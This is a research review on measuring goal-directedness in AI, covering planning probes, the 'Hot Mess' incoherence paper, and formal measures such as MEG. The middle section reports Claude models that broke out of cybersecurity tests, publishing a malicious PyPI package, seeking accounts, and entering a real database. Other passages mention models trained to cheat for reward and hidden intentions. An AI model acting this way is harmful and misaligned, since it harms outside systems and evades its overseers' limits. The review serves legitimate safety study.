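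The studies disagree partly over what counts as evidence. *What's the plan?* (2026) reported implicit planning in 23 open models, some with as few as a billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that in the larger models a probe can read the coming rhyme at the line break before the second line. To test whether the models use this information, they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run with a different rhyme, and counted how often the new rhyme appeared. In Gemma-3-27B it appeared up to 63% of the time. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect, because the model kept using the earlier word it had to rhyme with.

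A person who thinks of a rhyme only on reaching the end of a line hasn't planned it, even if they had the sound of the earlier word in their head. Ma and Rui's test can distinguish planning a rhyme from merely retaining the earlier sound, which a probe alone can't do. Where planning did occur, its target was a word in the model's own text, about eight tokens away. Such planning is a small piece of consequentialism in Arbital's sense, but it doesn't require the model to compare many candidates, as an optimizer_1 does, and it isn't a tendency to influence anything outside the text.

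### "The Hot Mess of AI"

These studies all look for structure inside a network, whereas Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied models' mistakes in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal. Most arguments about AI seizing power assume that the system stays a coherent optimizer over a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues doubted that models would do this by default, and wrote that language models before reinforcement learning "are dynamical systems, but not optimizers".

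A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, so a system can be both a dynamical system and an optimizer. Flint's optimizing systems are all dynamical systems, including the ball in the valley. Hägele and colleagues accept this but claim that optimizers are a vanishingly small part of the space of dynamical systems, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. "Not optimizers" also has to mean "not optimizers_2", because von Oswald's networks ran an optimization algorithm internally without any reinforcement learning.

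To measure how a model fails, the researchers ran it many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence here means variance divided by error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

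They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on several kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU);
- repairs to real software, scored by how many tests the result passes (SWE-bench);
- questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would want to survive.

They also trained their own transformers to imitate a program that lowers the value of a mathematical function step by step. They reported an earlier survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models, and tended to judge the more intelligent ones less coherent.

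The paper's best-supported finding is that incoherence rises as the model reasons longer or takes more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but incoherence was substantially higher in the group with more reasoning. Another possible explanation is that some questions have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible, in which case the pattern may reflect the questions rather than the model.

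Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as transformers grew larger. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

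Setting models to reason more improved accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. It divides the variance by the number of answers and doesn't change the bias, so if squared bias is 1 and variance is 3, averaging three answers lowers incoherence from 75% to 50%. An AI acting in the world often can't do this, because many actions, such as sending an email, can't be repeated and averaged.

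The researchers concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They made an exception for wrong goals that training rewards, because they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable.

### What a high score means

A simple calculation shows that the score is a poor measure of danger. Suppose two programs send out a firm's vans, which should leave at eight. The first program is ten minutes late one day in 100 and on time otherwise. Its average delay is 0.1 minutes, so its squared bias is 0.01. Its average squared delay is $100/100 = 1$, so its variance is 0.99. The second program is ten minutes late every day, so its squared bias is 100 and its variance is zero.

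| Program | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late one day in 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 99% |
| Late every day | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

If a system fails with probability $p$ and always in the same way, its incoherence score is $1 - p$, so more reliable systems score as more incoherent. This holds even if each failure is a deliberate and skilful attempt to do the same harmful thing.

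The LessWrong writer RobertM made a similar point in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would be almost maximally incoherent, and asked why that should reassure anyone. A rock, which does the same thing whatever happens, would count as extremely coherent. He also objected that a consistent error can come from inability. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question is probably bad at chemistry, and its answer is hardly evidence of a goal. (Studies in which models cross a grid or build with blocks at least give them a goal.) An AI that hides its intentions would look friendly, with only random errors, while people were measuring it.

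RobertM sharply criticized the argument that optimizers are a vanishingly small part of all dynamical systems. He quoted an answer from the model Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small part. Developers are making a considerable effort to build systems that solve hard problems over long periods, rather than picking systems at random. The rarity of optimizers is therefore no reason to expect incoherence, but this objection doesn't refute the measurements.

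One commenter noted that varied behaviour can be optimal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player's choices would have high variance. This objection applies more to using the measure on games and negotiations than to the experiments, where nearly every task had a definite right answer.

Another commenter defended the research, arguing that an AI with excellent general abilities and the wrong objective can usually tell which action serves that objective best, so it should fail in the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a model isn't this kind of AI. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak when the failures are wrong exam answers, since an AI with the wrong objective might have no reason to fail the exam.

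One of the researchers replied to RobertM that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They hadn't studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The blog post by Hägele and colleagues originally called language models "dynamical systems, not optimizers", and the revised version calls them "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers". Both changes bring the words closer to what the experiments measured. The finding about long reasoning is still evidence against assuming that a model which works on a task for hours will make the same mistakes on every attempt, though whether it steers towards something during any one attempt is a separate question.

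### Models that left the test

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and there was. In September Anthropic published a long assessment of the models' behaviour.

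The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read in a document that a user at the fictional target company would regularly install software that didn't yet exist on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. It set out to publish a malicious program under that name and wait. Registering required an email address, and getting one required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It had taken more than 1,800 actions when the session ran out of time.

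"Optimizer_2" fits this behaviour well, at least within the task. The model kept working towards the flag through hundreds of failures and changed its route when something blocked it, much as the torpedo does in Lee and McShea's tests. "Consequentialist" in Arbital's sense is also reasonable. The plan depended on forecasting what a user would do, and each step was useful only because it led to the next. Individual tricks may have come from training data, but habit doesn't easily explain the whole chain. The search for money and accounts is a small example of instrumental reasoning. The assessment doesn't show whether the network ran an internal search, so we can't tell from it whether the model is an optimizer_1.

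The evidence doesn't suggest that the models sought power beyond the exercise. Anthropic found no goals other than the assigned task, no attempt to hide what the models had done and no cooperation between them. Some of the models also tried to stop. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to leave a task that had become impossible before it attacked a real machine. When Anthropic replayed another incident and gave the model a way to end the task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A system whose only goal was the flag would have had no reason to leave while there was anything left to try.

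Mythos 5 also did not act like a maximizer of a fixed utility function. Anthropic replayed its transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The reminder gave the same information in both positions, so a fixed set of preferences doesn't easily explain the difference. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model keeps going because it has been going. This behavior is closer to what Carlsmith calls "messy" goal-directedness.

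The model did have something like a rule against attacking real systems. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the program by its original route. With weaker evidence, it wrote more often that the target might be real but went ahead about as often as before. At one point, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it wrote this from about 11% to 88%. In its reasoning during the incident itself, the model treated only 1% of what it saw as evidence of the real internet, while other copies of it, shown each piece separately, judged 79% to be real.

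Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. An AI that rejects forbidden actions, as Carlsmith proposes, would still be vulnerable to it, because the AI could understand what "forbidden" means and still misjudge whether a particular action was forbidden. Readings of the model's activations gave weak evidence that it had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and later wrote that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, has also agreed to investigate the incidents.

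"Hot mess" doesn't describe these models well either. In 150 simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If each run counts as an attempt at the same task and a harmful action counts as an error, the formula $1 - p$ gives an incoherence of 18% for Mythos 5, 69% for Opus 5 and 67% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are rough because an automated tester varied the runs. The newer models score as more incoherent only because they did harm less often.

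Anthropic didn't find a single cause. While developing Mythos 5, it had trained one version on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that they were impossible. It released a version without that training because its employees found that version much more usable, and it now considers that choice a mistake. A separate simulation was modelled on an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the released Claude models that Anthropic tested carried out the simulated attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat for reward carried it out in 38% of runs.

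## 2018 to 2026: attempts to measure goal-directedness

Anthropic's detailed descriptions of how its models behaved in four incidents don't show whether one model is more goal-directed than another, or by how much. Researchers have been trying to quantify goal-directedness since 2018. They have measured several different things under that name, so a system can score high on one measure and low on another.

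### The intentional stance

Most of the measures go back to an idea of Daniel Dennett's. People can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which Dennett called the physical stance. They can also take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it would believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett thought people are justified in saying that a thing has goals when the intentional stance is useful for predicting it, whatever is inside it.

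*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains the idea with three cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, so Newton's laws predict it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The third case is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network could play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

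So a system that only reacts can have goals in Dennett's sense. This is a much wider sense than Arbital's "consequentialist", which requires forecasts.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two families of description. A "device" description is a rule that says which output follows which input, and an "agent" description names a goal and says that the system mostly does what is best for it. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

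$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had only four goals, one for each balloon. A device description was a table that gave the next move for each combination of the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are about 280 trillion such tables. The numbers below are minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description.

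| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. It also means that naming the goal shortens the description of the path by about 10 bits, so the comparison is a working version of the message-length test Yudkowsky proposed in 2008.

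The result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. If an agent may occasionally change its goal, the agent description fits better, scoring 30.3 against 64.5 for the device description. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent description's score rises to 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device. The result also depends on which devices are allowed. If any computer program can be a device, then so can a program that plans routes to balloons, so the device description can never be worse than the agent description by more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call their definition of agency relative.

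### Would it behave differently if the world worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raised two objections to the 2018 method. The first is that an observer who looks only at what a system does might class a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because it reduces the flow of water as well as anything could. The second is that when a system makes just one yes-or-no choice, no description of its goal can be shorter than the choice itself.

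Kenton and colleagues propose to call a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the opposite way with probability 0.75, a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the change will choose left. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper gives algorithms for identifying, from the results of such experiments, which parts of a system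 are decisions and what those decisions are for.

By this definition a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes after training. The test resembles Arbital's case of the Pong program whose controls someone swaps. The two-line rule in the corridor fails the test, although it is an optimizer_2. A system can pass without making forecasts, since a learner can adapt by trial and error.

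Language models complicate the point about trained policies. Their parameters stay fixed after training, but a user can tell a model in the prompt that "up" now moves the paddle down. If the model then plays differently, it has adapted without retraining and seems to count as an agent, at least with respect to that change.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The 2022 test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote "Discovering Agents", wanted to measure degrees of goal-directedness instead. They also objected that the older algorithms give different answers for the same mouse depending on whether the modeller has labelled certain variables as "mechanisms", and that nothing determines which variables should be labelled this way.

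In their definition, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that someone can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it is optimizing that function. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It takes three steps:

1. The researcher decides which variables are the system's decisions and chooses a utility function that it might be optimizing.
2. For every level of expected utility the system could reach, from the worst to the best, the researcher finds the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness. Keeping it high avoids assuming habits that the goal doesn't explain.)
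3. The researcher takes whichever of these policies best predicts what the system really does, and compares its predictions with random guesses.

In symbols,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $\pi'$ ranges over the policies from the second step. For each decision $D$, $o_D$ is what the system can observe when making the decision, and $n_D$ is the number of options.

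Suppose a mouse sees that the cheese is on its left or on its right, each equally likely, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. (The paper labels the matching policy with 0.8, which is the probability of getting the cheese and not the expected utility.) The most random policy with this expected utility chooses the cheese with probability

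$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}, \quad \beta = \log 2$$

which is $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$. The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the policy chooses the better option. At 0 the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches one that always chooses the cheese.

This policy predicts the mouse's moves with an average log probability of $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best policy predicts every move with certainty, so its log probability is 0 and the score is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options.

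| Chance of going to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the second step also includes policies for the worst attainable levels of utility, and one of them predicts the avoider perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. A mouse that never gets the cheese must be responding to where the cheese is. They add that anyone who dislikes this can multiply the score by −1 when the system does worse than chance.

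### Keeping the utility function from being trivial

Shah's utility function, which gives 1 to whatever the system does, would ruin the measure if researchers allowed it. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, perfectly optimizes a utility function that gives 1 for going left, and so scores 0.69. To avoid this, researchers let the utility function depend only on chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and exclude the system's own actions. The utility function can then favor getting the cheese, favor not getting it, or treat both outcomes equally, and none of these helps predict a mouse that ignores the cheese. The left-going mouse gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, and scores 0.

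This works only if the remaining variables don't simply record the actions. In such a small grid, the mouse's final position records them, so the mouse would score 0.69 again if a researcher chose position as the target. Similarly, the twitching robot scores 0 if its twitches leave no trace, but it could get the maximum score if they left marks on the floor and the utility function could depend on those marks. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

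They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which wind sometimes blows the system towards a cliff. They computed optimal policies for goal regions of different sizes. Measured against the true reward, the score was 37.8 when the goal was one square, 16.8 when it was three and 18.9 when it was four. A larger goal is easier to reach, and success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it, because many policies would succeed. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted each policy, the score stayed between 32 and 35 for every goal size. The optimal policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted them better than the true one.

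Like Skalse's optimizer_2, MEG captures steering regardless of how the system does it. If the two-line rule has just two moves to get from the left end of the corridor to the right, it gets the maximum score of $2 \log 2$, or 1.39, for the goal of being at the right end. A planner that worked out the same route would get the same score. MEG also doesn't always distinguish means from ends. If a system's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. This makes distant goals easier to detect, but someone who finds a high score for keeping the power on may not know whether that is a final goal or a means to another one.

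The score also applies only to the situations in which researchers measured it. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of a maze. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as in "Discovering Agents", may help to separate true goals from those that only fit the behavior observed so far. They expect the calculation to be very slow for large systems.

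### Classifiers for sparse rewards

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure meant to be easier to compute. They generate one group of policies that are nearly optimal for some reward function and a second group using a less goal-directed method, such as choosing moves at random. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely it is to appear in the first group than in the second. They estimate this ratio with a classifier, a program trained to predict which group a policy came from. If the groups are equally large and the classifier assigns a 90% probability that a policy came from the first, the policy's score is $0.9/0.1 = 9$.

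They are most interested in sparse rewards, which are close to zero in nearly every state, because reaching them requires planning several steps ahead. This adds far-sightedness, which safety researchers want the concept to include but ordinary uses of "goal-directed" don't require. In random environments with ten states and four actions, the classifier's most useful feature was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies it rated as goal-directed stayed put less and could reach more states, a property that earlier research had linked to seeking power.

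The extension to language models is less convincing. Xu and Rivera trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring either every token in the answer or only one or ten random tokens. A classifier that read the models' activations could put the versions in the right order, even on a second set of problems. But all the versions were learning to predict the same kind of text, and being scored on one token doesn't require a model to look further ahead than being scored on all of them. The classifier shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace, which is far from showing that the models pursue a goal.

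### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A system may miss a target because it can't hit it or because it isn't trying. MEG gives a low score in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate the two, and defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

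$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance its capabilities allow} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair averages 17.5. Suppose tests of measuring alone show that a model is accurate enough to reach 17 on average. If its towers average 16.5, it has gained 1.5 centimetres over a random pair out of a possible 2, so it scores $1.5/2 = 0.75$. A model that measures less accurately and could reach only 16 scores 1 if it does reach 16, even though its towers are shorter. This fits the 2021 literature review's example of the poor chess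 player who is still trying to win.

The other main tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers while some moves went wrong and Wikipedia passages interrupted the work, and to do all this without knowing the heights in advance. For each task, the researchers tested the component skills separately, then simulated how well a model with those skills would do if it used them fully.

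They tested eight models in March and April 2025: three of Google's Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 centimetres, though no block in the experiment was that tall. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but it didn't, and it built a poor tower.

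High ability didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a 15-block tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

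The score depends on the assumption that models try harder on the small tests than on the large tasks. If a model is careless on both, the tests will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, since its developers may have trained it to finish quickly, even at some loss of accuracy. An AI that secretly wanted something else might score low too, because the score measures commitment to the *assigned* goal. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model is harmless.

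These eight models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on newer ones. The best of the eight scored so close to the maximum that the experiments couldn't show that they fell short of it, so new tests would probably need harder tasks. Claude Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in pursuit of its flag in 2026, so it isn't safe to assume that current models give up early.

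### Too much pursuit, or too little memory

*Just Do It!?* (2025) reported that agents that operate a computer were too determined, while some researchers were finding that models didn't try hard enough. The paper uses "blind goal-directedness" to mean pursuing a task regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible. The models showed intentions of this kind in 80.8% of cases on average, and a model trained specifically to use computers showed them in 73.3%. Two small models completed only 21.1% and 17.7% of the harmful tasks, but the study attributes this to limited ability.

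The two findings are compatible. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower is an example of both, since the model didn't fully use its ability to measure and also continued when it had reason to stop. A model with perfect judgement would score high on the block-building tasks and low on blind goal-directedness.

*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, also tests whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal during long runs, some of more than 100,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little that the simple test environment could not reliably measure its tendency to drift. Keeping to a goal is also different from working hard at it, because a model can remember its goal for hours and pursue it with little effort.

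### A language model in a grid world

Behaviour alone can't show whether a system that took a wrong turn had stopped pursuing its goal or was mistaken about where it was. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied both a model's behaviour and its internals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, text maps of square grids and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time. The model could see the whole map, and the researchers compared each step with the shortest paths.

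The model took optimal steps 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Walls affected its performance more than size did. It made no mistakes on open grids, but only 66.6% of its steps were optimal in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change its performance, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as going right.

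In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door before it could reach the goal. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps were towards it. When two paths were equally short, the model took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The behaviour resembles that of the trained player in the earlier maze game, which collected more keys than it could use, although this model usually didn't pick up the useless key.

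They then trained probes to read the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe recovered only 39.1% of the squares, but a small neural network recovered 75.7%. The resulting maps showed walls poorly and tended to mark several squares around the goal as the goal, but the square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the right one.

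The researchers used these maps to check whether the model's steps made sense given how it apparently represented the grid. On average, 82.5% of its steps were optimal on the recovered map. Of the steps that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the recovered map, so many of the mistakes may have come from an inaccurate map rather than from weak goal-directedness. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since at least one of the four possible moves is optimal on any map. Overall, the model's steps also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the recovered maps, which suggests that the probes missed some of the model's information about the grid.

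Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, they got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After it reasoned, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but the map became harder to decode and the later moves harder to predict. The model seemed to represent a rough plan at first and then mainly its next step.

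This is some evidence of planning as well as steering, but it is weaker than the evidence from the Sokoban network. When the researchers altered activations in one layer at the places where the probes had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the answer. A probe can recover information that the model isn't using at that point. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, from the ICLR conference, also proposes interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

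### Can any of these measures be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no amount of refinement will make goal-directedness an objective measurement. They argue mostly through variations on the mouse.

Suppose there is no cheese in the grid. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any system goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. The formula for MEG doesn't have this result. If nothing the mouse does affects its utility, all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is pure guessing. The best prediction of its moves is then no better than a guess, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest score available in this grid, but that doesn't make the measure permissive,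 because a score of 0 means there is no evidence that any mouse has the goal.

The case does reveal a problem in the other direction. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there also scores 0, like the knights looking for the Grail. To detect what it wants, someone has to measure it in grids that sometimes contain cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that conditioning on capability might deal with cases like this one, but the formula of Everitt and colleagues gives no score at all here. With no cheese, actual, random and best possible performance are all the same, so the formula divides 0 by 0.

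In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no causal influence on, but it's unclear whether that covers a mouse whose choice affects its path but never the result. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed towards the black hole depends on how one formalizes the situation. But the score is 0 under any formalization in which the utility function concerns only whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, because all policies still have equal utility. If the utility function distinguishes falling in from the left and falling in from the right, a mouse with a consistent preference gets a positive score. The modeller's choices do matter, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, but the relevant choice here is the target.

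Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese right now. If all the cheese in the experiment is yellow, a utility function for cheese and one for yellow things predict the mouse's behavior equally well and get the same score. An experimenter can separate the two by adding white cheese and a yellow sponge, but other pairs will always remain. The CliffWorld results also support the objection. The policy was computed for a goal of four squares, but a narrower goal found by the search fit it better, scoring 35.4 compared with 18.9 for the original goal.

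Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each able to see what the other does. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on what the other will do, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the formula for MEG doesn't allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

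That is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't always arise. If the mice take turns, each move affects only later moves, so there is no loop. A researcher who can run the experiment many times could also treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment and measure the first mouse's behaviour there. The score would then hold only when the first mouse is paired with that second mouse. A mouse might look very goal-directed next to a slow rival and much less so next to a fast one.

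Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that anyone can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. That result covers only those classifiers and raw weights, which are much harder to interpret than the activations that Xu and Rivera used. The probes of GPT-OSS-20B did recover the goal's approximate position, but the prompt had given the model that position, so recovering it doesn't show that the model was trying to get there.

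How much the objection matters depends on what people want from a measure. Orseau and colleagues already accept that their result is relative to an observer, and MacDermott and colleagues describe theirs as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. Once the researcher has fixed the target, the possible actions and the environment, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a model blocking administrators' access to its own weights, and someone worried about this can choose that access as the target. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations. This avoids defining goals in advance, but somebody still has to decide which behaviour is alarming.

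### Goal-directedness in criteria and thresholds

By 2026, people were proposing to use such measures to decide what counts as an AI agent and how closely humans should supervise it. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys existing tests under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. It defines goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. This definition includes competence, which Everitt and colleagues took pains to exclude from theirs.

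The headings also overlap. Lassiter and Bent list a standard navigation score under interaction with the environment. The score is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the system took, or 0 if the system never arrived. A robot that takes 20 steps to reach a goal 10 steps away scores 0.5. Arghal and colleagues judged goal-directedness in their grids in a very similar way.

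Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, go further and propose levels that could trigger stricter oversight. They worry that when an AI causes harm through a chain of actions that nobody specified, the developer may lack the state of mind the law requires, the user may be too far from the decision, and the AI can't bear legal duties. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence. The average of the five scores determines the level:

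| Average score | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 |
| 1 to below 2 | 1 |
| 2 to below 3 | 2 |
| 3 to below 3.6 | 3 |
| 3.6 or above | 4 |

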